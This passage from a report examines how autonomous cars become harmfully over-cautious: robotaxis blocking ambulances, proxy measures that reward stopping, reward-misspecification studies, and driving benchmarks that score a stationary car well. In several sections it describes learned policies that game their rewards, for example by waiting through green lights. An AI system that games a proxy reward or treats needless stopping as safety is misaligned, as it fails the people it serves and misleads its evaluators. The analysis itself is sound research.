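Robotaxis have also blocked emergency vehicles outside San Francisco and without a power cut. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but a fraction of rides is a poor measure of this harm, because a two-minute stop that may bother nobody on an empty street at night could lead to a death outside a fire station.

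When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it found that none of the immobilised cars it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. But it concluded that the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. Its finding concerns crashes and injuries resulting from the stopped cars, and includes no figures for late ambulances, delayed buses or the time firefighters spent moving cars.

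A stopped car can also put people at risk of a crash. Understanding AI describes a crash that happened after a Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A pickup truck lost control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

To measure these harms, companies would need to log the location, duration and cause of every stop in a traffic lane. Cities could match the log against the recorded movements of buses and emergency vehicles. They should count other demands on emergency services separately. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 incidents involving sleeping robotaxi passengers in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Those incidents also take up responders' time, but they are not evidence of over-cautious driving.

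### Slow trips and riders who switch

Passengers lose time to long routes, slow driving and missed pick-ups. The natural measure is the time from request to arrival, compared with a human-driven trip between the same places at the same time of day. Cancelled trips have no arrival time, so they need a separate count. The worst delays can also be hard to see in an average. If one trip in 100 arrives 20 minutes late and the rest are on time, the average delay is only 12 seconds.

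Restrictions on the service can also lengthen trips. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after problems in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). California was responding to dangerous driving rather than timid driving, but some riders will now spend longer on surface streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile. Later that month, Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service before a storm (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). This was sensible because Waymos had driven into floodwater elsewhere, but riders had to find another way to travel.

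What they choose instead affects how many people get hurt. Suppose riders travel 100 million miles in robotaxis that have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the rate on Waymo's hub. An update makes the cars more cautious and cuts that rate by 10%, to 0.603. It also makes trips slower, so some riders switch to human drivers, who have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Before the update there were 67 injury crashes. Afterwards the total depends on how much of the travel switches:

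| Miles that switch | Robotaxi injury crashes | Human-driven injury crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3 | 0 | 60.3 |
| 2% | 59.1 | 7.5 | 66.6 |
| 5% | 57.3 | 18.9 | 76.1 |
| 10% | 54.3 | 37.7 | 92.0 |

The company would report the same 10% improvement in every row. If *r* is the robotaxi's original crash rate, *h* the human rate and *c* the proportion by which the update cuts the robotaxi's rate, the total starts to rise once the share of miles that switch exceeds

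$$x = \frac{c\,r}{h-(1-c)\,r}$$

which is 2.1% here. With the lower injury rates that IIHS found for both groups, it is 2.3%. The result depends more on what the riders switch to. If their new way of travelling has half the crash rate of the human benchmark, because they take a bus or find a careful driver, the break-even share rises to 5.2%. A larger safety gain also leaves more room for delay. An update that halved the robotaxi's crash rate would be worthwhile unless nearly 10% of the miles switched.

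Waymo and its competitors could estimate the real share by delaying an update in some areas and comparing how many riders keep using the service with and without it. They would also need to ask riders who stopped how they travel now.

### Weighing a stop against a crash

Most of these harms are minor compared with a serious injury. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death than human drivers do over the same distance, and only a very large number of delays, such as late buses, would outweigh that difference. Stopping is also the right response when a car cannot tell whether it is safe to go. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) described an online debate after the power cut about whether it was so wrong to expect the cars to be cautious.

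Waymo's advantage over human drivers cannot justify every stop its cars make. Whether a stop was justified depends on how it compares with what else the car could have done at that moment, such as crossing slowly or pulling over to the kerb.

The figures from the power cut allow a rough comparison between the risk of crossing a dark signal and the risk of stopping for a long time. Waymo says its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals without incident. If so, the risk of an incident is unlikely to have been above 3 in 7,000, or about 1 in 2,300 crossings, by the same reasoning used earlier to rule out a given death rate. At least three of the nearly 1,600 long stoppages, or about 1 in 530, hindered emergency services. On these numbers, a long stop was more likely to hinder an emergency crew than a crossing was to cause an incident.

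That does not yet show that the cars should have gone ahead without asking. An incident at a junction could injure several people, while delaying a fire engine might not affect the fire. The 7,000 crossings also include some that an operator confirmed, and the cars may have asked for help at the most dangerous junctions.

Better evidence exists or could be collected. Hospitals and dispatchers could compare patients whose ambulances got stuck with similar patients whose ambulances did not, though detecting a difference in survival would take many cases. Waymo could replay the stops in simulation to estimate the risk of proceeding. It could also publish how often its operators, when asked, approved the car's planned action. If they did so nearly every time, and the few plans they rejected would not have led to crashes, then most of the waiting on 20 December did not make anyone safer.

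## What happens when a collision measure becomes the target

When engineers or a training algorithm optimize for a low collision rate, they can lower the rate by replacing a small collision risk with a larger harm that the rate doesn't count.

This is the problem behind Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The version most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on British universities. Neither version explains what causes the collapse, which matters because the remedy depends on the cause.

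### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects both quality and luck, so choosing the best score also selects for good luck. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its software over a million miles each, and all 20 have a true rate of five crashes per million miles. By chance, the best of the 20 will have only about 1.4 crashes on average. The company releases that version expecting 72% fewer crashes, but its true rate is still five per million miles. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with an inexact measure, but retesting the chosen version over new miles at least gives an unbiased estimate of its crash rate.

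Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its usual link to the goal no longer holds. A car that slows a little more near parked vans has fewer collisions and is also driving better. But a low collision rate no longer indicates good driving when a car crawls at 10 mph on a 40 mph road, or stops in its lane whenever its sensor readings are unclear. Such a car obstructs traffic, and most of the harm it does is to the people around it.

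Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't improve the outcome it is meant to track. Software that detects hazards late brakes hard more often and also has more collisions, so a count of hard braking is a useful warning. Suppose a company responds by capping deceleration at 3.9 m/s². Hard braking disappears from its records, but the software still detects hazards late, and the car now hits people it could have avoided by braking harder.

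Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Suppose a regulator licenses fleets by their crashes per mile, and a company has 10 crashes in 2 million miles of city driving, or five per million. The company then drives another 2 million miles in quiet suburbs and has two more crashes. Its rate falls to three per million, although its city driving is no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Weighting the human benchmark by area, as Waymo does, would remove much of the gain from driving on quiet streets, but not the gain from driving at quiet hours.

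Over-cautious driving fits the extremal variant best, because caution usually helps in moderation but not at the extreme. It is also partly causal, because slowing down can lower the collision rate without improving how well the car perceives the road. If a company made its cars over-cautious to satisfy a regulator, that would be adversarial as well.

Goodhart's law applies only loosely when nobody was optimising a measure. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals worked in small power cuts and failed in a large one. This looks like an extremal failure, but Waymo had added the checks as a precaution, not to improve a score. The Cruise and Zoox braking recalls concerned software errors, and neither company's account mentions a collision target.

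### A worked model of caution

An invented example shows how a measure can be a good guide at first and a bad one later. Suppose engineers can choose a caution setting *c* from 0 to 3. Higher settings make the car slow down earlier and stop more readily when it is unsure. Per million miles, the car has

$$A(c) = 8e^{-c} \quad \text{at-fault crashes}$$

$$S(c) = 2 + c^2 \quad \text{struck-from-behind crashes}$$

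Each increase in caution prevents fewer at-fault crashes than the last, because earlier increases have already prevented the easiest ones. Crashes in which the car is hit from behind rise slowly at first and then quickly, as its stops become harder for other drivers to anticipate.

| Caution setting | At-fault | Struck from behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
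| 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 11.4 |

The total is lowest where one more small step of caution would add as many crashes as it prevents:

$$-8e^{-c} + 2c = 0, \quad \text{so } ce^{c} = 4 \text{ and } c \approx 1.2$$

At that setting the car has about 5.85 crashes per million miles. A team that tried only settings up to 1 would find the at-fault count an excellent guide to total crashes, since both fall with every step. If the team kept lowering the at-fault count, it would choose a setting of 3. At-fault crashes would then be 95% lower than with no caution, but total crashes would be 14% higher.

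The team could fairly reply that at-fault crashes are worse than being hit from behind, which justifies more caution. If the average at-fault crash does three times as much harm, the best setting rises to about 1.9. To justify a setting of 3, it would have to do at least 15 times as much harm.

The model so far ignores lost progress. Suppose each unit of caution delays people by an amount that the team considers as bad as *k* crashes per million miles, so the quantity to minimise becomes *A*(*c*) + *S*(*c*) + *kc*. The best setting falls as *k* rises:

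| Cost of lost progress (*k*) | Best setting, counting all crashes | Setting chosen, counting only at-fault crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows that a penalty for lost progress can partly make up for leaving out rear impacts. With *k* at 2, a team that counts only at-fault crashes chooses 1.39, where total crashes are 5.9, almost the minimum. This result is luck, and the team would go wrong again if, for example, the cars moved to a city where drivers follow more closely.

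Real fleets may have quite different curves. Waymo's record suggests that a fleet can become much safer without a steep rise in rear-end injuries. Finding a particular fleet's curves requires measuring both kinds of crash at several settings.

### Why optimisation helps first and hurts later

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each one and adjusts its policy to collect more. The formula that sets those rewards, called the reward function, is usually a proxy for a true reward that the designers care about but cannot write down exactly.

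A driving policy determines how often the car takes each action *a* in each situation *s*. (The mathematics gives less weight to later moments.) These frequencies together make up the policy's occupancy measure, *η*. The policy's expected reward is each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, all added up:

$$J_R = \sum_{s,a} \eta(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

This lets us treat a policy as a point and a reward function as a direction. Training moves the point as far as it can in the direction of the proxy. The point cannot go everywhere because some combinations of frequencies are impossible. For instance, a car cannot spend time in an intersection without first approaching it. The possible points form a solid shape with flat faces and sharp corners.

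Let *θ* be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, with both scaled to a length of one. While the point is inside the shape, it can move straight along the proxy's direction. Each unit of movement changes the true reward by cos *θ*, which is positive if *θ* is less than 90°. Eventually the point reaches a face and can then increase the proxy only by sliding along that face.

In two dimensions, suppose the face turns the path by an angle *φ*, away from the true reward. Each further unit of movement changes the two rewards by

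$$\Delta_{\text{proxy}} = \cos\varphi, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true}} = \cos(\theta + \varphi)$$

The true reward starts to fall if *θ* + *φ* is more than 90°. With *θ* at 60° and *φ* at 45°, the proxy still rises by 0.71 per unit while the true reward falls by 0.26. Something similar can happen in driving. Early in training, the car can avoid collisions by improving its steering and timing, without making anyone worse off. When those improvements run out, it may have to give up progress to avoid more collisions.

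Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens using small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the pattern is common but not inevitable. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of the risk for a driving policy.

Their remedy is to stop training early, as soon as the gain in the proxy per unit of movement drops below sin *θ*. In the two-dimensional example this is exactly the right moment, because cos *φ* is less than sin *θ* whenever the two angles total more than 90°. With *θ* at 60° the threshold is 0.87, so a gain of 0.71 stops training at the bend.

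The rule assumes that the designers know an upper limit for *θ*. If they believed the angle was at most 30° when it was really 60°, they would set the threshold at 0.5. Training would then continue past the bend and the true reward would fall. They also need to estimate how far the policy has moved, which can take a lot of computation and be imprecise in a large simulation.

Even with the right angle, stopping early can lose reward. The true reward might lie on the other side of the proxy, and then sliding along the face would have raised it by 0.97 per unit. The rule has to account for both possibilities. In the experiments, it prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem.

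For self-driving cars, the hard part is estimating *θ*, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest doing from expert judgements of the true reward. A company could ask driving examiners to rate a sample of trips, taking delays and discomfort into account. If it can get these ratings, it should also use them to judge the finished policy directly.

### A car that stopped to raise the average speed

The decline can also be sudden. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway where a learned policy controlled the cars joining from a ramp. The aim was to keep everyone's commute short, but the reward was based on average vehicle speed. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

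Average speed can rise when a car fails to merge, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 cars on the highway slow to 25 m/s to let in one car travelling at 20 m/s. The average speed of the 21 cars is 24.8 m/s. If the merging car stays stopped on the ramp, the others can drive at 28 m/s and the average rises to 26.7 m/s, even though the person in the stopped car never reaches their destination.

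This car was rewarded for speed, so it did not stop out of caution. The example is a reason not to assume that every measure of progress will cure timid driving. An average over all traffic can improve when one car stops, so evaluators also need to check whether each car reaches its destination. Pan and colleagues tried four faulty rewards in traffic simulations. Three of them made the true outcome worse, and in all three the change came abruptly as the neural networks grew. A company could therefore see steady improvement over several versions of its software and then an abrupt decline in the next.

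Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same kind of traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies*. Under human-like driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised speed alone, the correlation broke down, and commutes became worse than under the human-like policy they had started from.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the new policy strays from the starting policy, called the base policy. They measure how far it strays by comparing the situations the car ends up in as well as the actions it takes, because a slightly greater tendency to brake can leave a car stopped on a ramp, which would hardly ever happen under the base policy. They proved that, with a large enough penalty, a gain in the penalised proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward. They also found that the method improved the true reward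 in all their test environments.

The size of the penalty depends on how closely the proxy and the true reward correlate, so designers again need to know something about what they really want. The base policy matters too. A human-like one would discourage parking on a ramp, but a timid one would make needless stops harder to train away.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A reward function implies a limit on how dangerous driving can be before the car should stay parked. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and calculated this limit for the nine whose reward functions allowed it.

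Knox and colleagues first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. One of the seven was published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward function gave a point for every metre of progress and took off very little for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, they calculated that the car that crashed would score 501 points and the parked car would score none.

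For the other two reward functions, they calculated an indifference point, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked score equally. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the chance that the trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equal when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

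$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The top of the fraction is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the bottom is what it gains by arriving. Each crash also includes half a trip of driving, so if a full trip has length *L*, the distance per collision is

$$D = L\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

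Take a 2018 reward function from Isele and colleagues for driving through an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres:

- A successful crossing has 20 time steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway has 10 time steps and scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
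- A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 time steps, and scores −1.

A crash scores 9.1 points less than staying put, and a successful crossing scores 1.8 points more. Going and staying put therefore score equally on average when there are 5.06 successful crossings for each crash, which makes *D* about 0.11 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashes in slightly fewer than one in six attempts scores better than one that stays put.

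The most risk-averse of the nine was LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its indifference point is 1.02 kilometres per collision. (The paper's printed score for the crash, −515.71, is an error; the published result comes from the correct figure of about −2,342.) Knox and colleagues compared this point with a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans, made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. A car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward.

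Cars trained on such rewards will not necessarily drive that badly. A collision still scores lower than arriving safely, so training still discourages it. The indifference point matters most when not driving at all may be the right choice, for example in thick fog. The rewards also came from research in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, and one of the nine was for a racing game. Still, the calculation takes only a few minutes and reveals a judgement that the designers probably didn't mean to make.

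Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such rewards can discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which can hide a flaw until the car drives somewhere new.

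Progress is hard to score too. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always leaves its passenger halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but most people would prefer the second. As one solution, they suggest expressing every harm and benefit in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. Assuming an hour of delay costs $20, preventing one death is worth 580,000 hours of delay, or about 35 million one-minute delays. By that standard, saving lives justifies a lot of caution, while preventing only scratches justifies much less.

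### Learning not to move

The obvious response to such lenient rewards is to make collisions cost more. In the intersection example, suppose we want driving and staying parked to score equally only when the car is as safe as the human drivers in the IIHS study, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. That is one crash every 396,000 kilometres. The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 36 million, with the reward for success still at 1. (Intersections are more dangerous than the average stretch of road, so this is somewhat too strict.)

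A penalty of that size creates the opposite problem. At the start of training, a car drives almost at random. If it crashes in half its attempts, it averages about −18 million points per attempt, compared with −1 for staying still. The algorithm soon learns not to move, so the car gathers no experience that could improve its driving. Even with the original penalty of 10, the untrained car averages −4.65, which is still worse than staying still.

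Not moving is the right choice for a driver that crashes half the time, but training gets stuck on that policy even though a much better one exists.

Researchers have run into this problem in practice. *DriveMind* (2025) describes earlier methods whose rewards consisted only of penalties. Because driving earned no reward, training produced cars that hardly moved. Another reward did encourage driving, but its safety penalties were so large that the ride was comfortable and the car was often far too cautious.

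Knox and colleagues accept that the risk is real but do not think it justifies a permanently lenient reward. One solution is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that trying to drive is not hopeless. Another is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its full value as the car improves. Designers should base that full value on the risk they would accept on real roads.

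### Reward design since 2025

Several recent systems raise their penalties during training. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) increases the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2% of training to keep the car from learning to stand still. The trained policy then drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 kilometres on a test track, at up to 33.6 km/h, without human intervention. This is good evidence that a car can learn to drive under meaningful penalties. But the simulator contained only stationary obstacles, so the car could not learn how its braking affects a driver behind it.

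*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, while reducing the reward for progress to zero. If *ρ* runs from 0 at the start of this schedule to 1 at the end, and *λ* is the final size of the penalties relative to their starting size, the two multipliers are

$$m_{\text{collision}} = 1 + (\lambda - 1)\rho, \qquad m_{\text{progress}} = 1 - \rho$$

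With *λ* at 5, an invented value, the collision penalty has tripled and the progress reward has halved by the midpoint of the schedule. This is close to what Knox and colleagues proposed. Removing the progress reward is reasonable here because the cars also earn a reward for reaching their goal. Without that goal reward, the final stage would bring back the incentive to stay still.

Another approach is to penalize waiting. *CORAL* (2026) uses an idle penalty that grows while the car is stuck, and separately rewards the car for stopping correctly at red lights and setting off again on green. The penalty and the reward have to be balanced, because too large a penalty encourages the car to go when it should wait, and too large a reward for stopping can encourage needless stops.

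In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that cars trained with an older reward called Roach sometimes stopped needlessly. Roach rewarded cars for matching a desired speed, which was zero at a red light. Lights in the CARLA simulator often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to wait through the green because the light would soon turn red again and they could earn easy rewards for standing still. Most later unlearned this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights. Researchers often call such behaviour reward hacking, but Knox and colleagues object that using the term means blaming the software for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

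Roach also ended a training run if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the lane that a route planner had chosen in advance. This rule, rather than a collision penalty, made the car stop needlessly when another vehicle was in the way and wait for it to pass, even on a highway. Jaeger and colleagues note that this could lead to rear-end collisions.

Their alternative mainly rewards the car for completing its route. At each step the reward is

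$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where *RC<sub>t</sub>* is the percentage of the route covered in that step. The factors *p<sub>t</sub>* reduce the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run, and *T* takes off one more point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn extra by waiting at lights.

This reward fails the first test that Knox and colleagues used, because a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores nothing. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that an unskilled car would not lose points for setting off. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route, so an early crash loses most of the available points, but a crash after 98% of the route loses only three. The reward also never favors refusing a trip that is too dangerous.

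Even so, the resulting car was much safer than the one trained with Roach's reward. It had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles and 98% fewer with pedestrians in the same simulated tests. It was also trained on about 30 times as much data, so the new reward does not explain all of the improvement. But training with the old reward could not easily have made use of so much data. When the researchers trained Roach on larger batches of experience, its training got stuck at not driving on many routes.

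*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) also considers penalising collisions indirectly, by removing a car from the simulation when it collides so that it loses only the goal it would have reached. Explicit penalties can make a car's estimates of future reward too pessimistic, particularly early in training. The paper suggests that they can also work, as long as the car explores enough and receives enough positive reward.

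Designers also have to decide whether to penalize some harms more than others. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that if the penalty for leaving the road is smaller than the penalty for a collision, a car may learn to drive off the road instead of avoiding collisions. It therefore assigns the same penalty to both, and to driving on the wrong side. Equal penalties remove that incentive and may be useful for training, but they are a poor way to judge the trained car, because running onto an empty verge is usually much less harmful than hitting somebody.

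*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) avoids choosing a single collision penalty by drawing the weight on collisions at random between 0 and 3 during training. Researchers can then see how behaviour changes with the penalty, much as they can by varying the setting in the caution model, but this doesn't establish which value to use on real roads.

Designers can also close loopholes in the measure before they optimise it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a score that compares a car's planned path with paths rated by people. The standard score checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so a policy could do well with a strange path in between. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths, so the policy could learn to copy whichever one is easiest. For training, the researchers check the plan every second and combine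 all the rated paths. They still report the standard score so that others can compare results.

Closing known loopholes does not remove unknown ones. Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that several policies had higher driving scores after optimisation but had become worse in ways that barely affected those scores.

Such loopholes are especially likely in how a car affects other traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, found that studies seldom examine how a reward affects traffic flow. Most studies combine all their aims into a single reward value, which hides how much the car has sacrificed one aim for another. A car trained on such a reward could delay everyone behind it without lowering its score.

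## Reading simulation scores: how a stopped or timid car does well

Researchers without a fleet on the road compare driving policies on simulation benchmarks. The scoring formula usually combines collisions with progress, comfort and some traffic rules, so a car that avoids collisions by hardly moving should lose points. Whether it does depends on which collisions count and how many points a car gets while standing still.

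This section covers three benchmarks. nuPlan uses scenes from 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. NAVSIM uses part of the same recordings to test four-second driving plans. In the CARLA simulator, cars drive routes through invented towns.

### Traffic that cannot react

nuPlan offers two kinds of traffic, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe. In non-reactive traffic, every other road user repeats its recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. In reactive traffic, simulated drivers follow their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead, using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings in both cases because their behaviour is hard to model.

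NAVSIM simplifies the simulation further by giving the policy sensor data only once. The policy commits to a four-second plan, which the program carries out while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the resulting score describes one plan in a fixed future rather than a longer drive among people who respond to the car.

Replayed traffic is realistic as long as the tested car does roughly what the recorded driver did. Take the two cars from the earlier example, 12 metres apart at 30 mph. The tested car now brakes where the recorded driver did not, so the replayed follower carries on at 30 mph:

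| Tested car brakes at | Human follower (1.5-second reaction) | Replayed follower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | Stops in time | Hits the car after 2.8 seconds |
| 8 m/s² | Hits the car at 27 mph | Hits the car after 1.7 seconds |

The replay produces a crash either way, so it cannot distinguish a gentle stop from a dangerous one.

Reactive traffic has the opposite fault. In its standard form, the Intelligent Driver Model simulates drivers who have no reaction time and are never distracted. A follower who brakes at 6 m/s² without delay needs a gap of only 3.7 metres to avoid hitting a car braking at 8 m/s², compared with 23.8 metres for the human follower. The simulated driver would therefore avoid many crashes that a human would have.

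### Which collisions count

Replayed vehicles drive into any car that slows down unexpectedly, so nuPlan's designers had good reason not to count every collision. Karnchanachari and colleagues penalise the tested car when it hits something stationary, a road user in front of it, or one in the next lane while changing lanes. The car gets no penalty when another vehicle hits it from behind or when it is stopped at the moment of contact.

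*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced that benchmark, has similar rules and acknowledges that they give little weight to what is behind the car. Consistent with that, a policy with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, while two policies with cameras on all sides scored 83.4 and 84.0.

Newer benchmarks have kept the exemption. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* follows nuPlan except during lane changes, which it identifies when the car overlaps two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres. *nuReasoning* (2026) also ignores contacts from behind and any contact while the car is stopped.

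These rules are fair to a car that stops for a child and is then hit by a recorded vehicle, but they treat a car that stops for no reason the same way. Under them, a stationary car is never at fault in a collision, even if it has stopped in the middle of a junction and a crossing vehicle hits its side.

### What a stationary car earns

NAVSIM's main measure is the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose its own plans:

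$$\text{PDM score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

The first two terms act as gates:

- *NC* is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and otherwise 1.
- *DAC* is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- *EP* is progress, the distance covered as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover.
- *TTC* is 1 unless the car's time-to-collision falls below a threshold.
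- *C* is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfort limits.

A car that stays still throughout a scene passes both gates. It has no progress, but it gets full marks for time-to-collision and comfort, so it scores

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{0 + 5 + 2}{12} = \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.58$$

On NAVSIM's standard test set, a policy that keeps its current speed and direction averages 0.21. A policy given only the car's own motion and whether to turn averages 0.66, and human drivers average 0.95. The stationary car's 0.58 is for a single scene in which it starts at rest. In most scenes it would already be moving and would have to stop first.

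The formula also deducts points for the lost progress and discomfort of needless braking, but not for a rear-end crash that the braking provokes. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 30 mph on a clear road, and the reference planner would continue at that speed, covering 53.6 metres in four seconds. The tested car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason and stops after 11.2 metres. It earns 21% of the progress mark and full marks for time-to-collision, but fails on comfort because the braking limit is 4.05 m/s² (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *When the Score Becomes the Target*). Its score is 0.50. If a car behind then hits it at 27 mph, the score is still 0.50, whereas a collision that counted would have reduced it to zero.

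The PDM score does not always favour timid driving. A car that makes full progress and otherwise drives perfectly, but fails a gate in a share *p* of scenes, averages 1 − *p*. Standing still scores higher only if *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, so slowing down that much raises the average only if it prevents a gate failure in more than 8% of scenes. On a real road, almost anyone would accept a 20% slower trip to avoid a crash in one of every 12 four-second stretches. The PDM score therefore gives a lot of credit to a car that never moves but also penalises a bold one too little, much like the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined.

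The progress mark can even penalise ordinary human caution. Human drivers get only 87.5% of it because the reference planner covers more ground than they do. A policy can beat them on progress by driving more boldly.

### When standing still gets full marks

A car that stays put at a red light is driving correctly, so a progress mark of zero would be unfair. Zhu and colleagues describe how NAVSIM handles this. The scorer takes the distances covered by the tested car and by the reference planner, counting either distance as zero if the car or planner failed a gate. If the larger distance is more than five metres, the tested car's progress mark is its own distance divided by the larger one. Otherwise, the car gets the full mark of 1 as long as it passed the gates, which is how a car waiting at a red light avoids a zero.

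Five metres in four seconds averages 2.8 mph, so the rule also covers a car that should be creeping forward in a queue or edging out to see past a parked van. A car that stays put scores 1 if the reference planner could have advanced 4.9 metres, but 0.58 if it could have advanced 5.1 metres. A car can therefore score 1 while hesitating unduly at a junction, which driving examiners mark as a fault.

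The choice of scenes determines how much this raises a policy's average. If the rule applied to one scene in 10, a car that never moved would average about 0.63 instead of 0.58. NAVSIM removed most such scenes by dropping those in which a car at constant speed and direction scored above 0.8. Before that, the constant-speed policy averaged 0.79 and human drivers 0.91. A PDM score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test set was used.

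nuPlan deals with stationary cars more strictly. It has a third gate, which sets the score to zero if the car's progress falls below a threshold. The weights are 5 for time-to-collision, 5 for progress relative to the human driver, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. Without the progress gate, a stationary car would score 11/16, or 0.69. With the gate it scores zero, but a very timid car can still do well. If covering a quarter of the human driver's distance is enough to pass, a car that does so scores 0.77 with full marks elsewhere. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving, and that a planner which merely avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that imitates people.

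*nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with a different model of reactive traffic, adds a measure of all-round performance: the share of scenes in which safety, comfort, efficiency and the other core scores are all above 0.5. A stationary car would fail on efficiency, but a moderately timid car could pass.

NAVSIM's second version gives a stationary car more credit than the first. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets out its formula, which adds gates for driving direction (*DDC*) and traffic lights (*TL*), and marks for lane keeping (*LK*) and for consistent motion between successive plans (*EC*):

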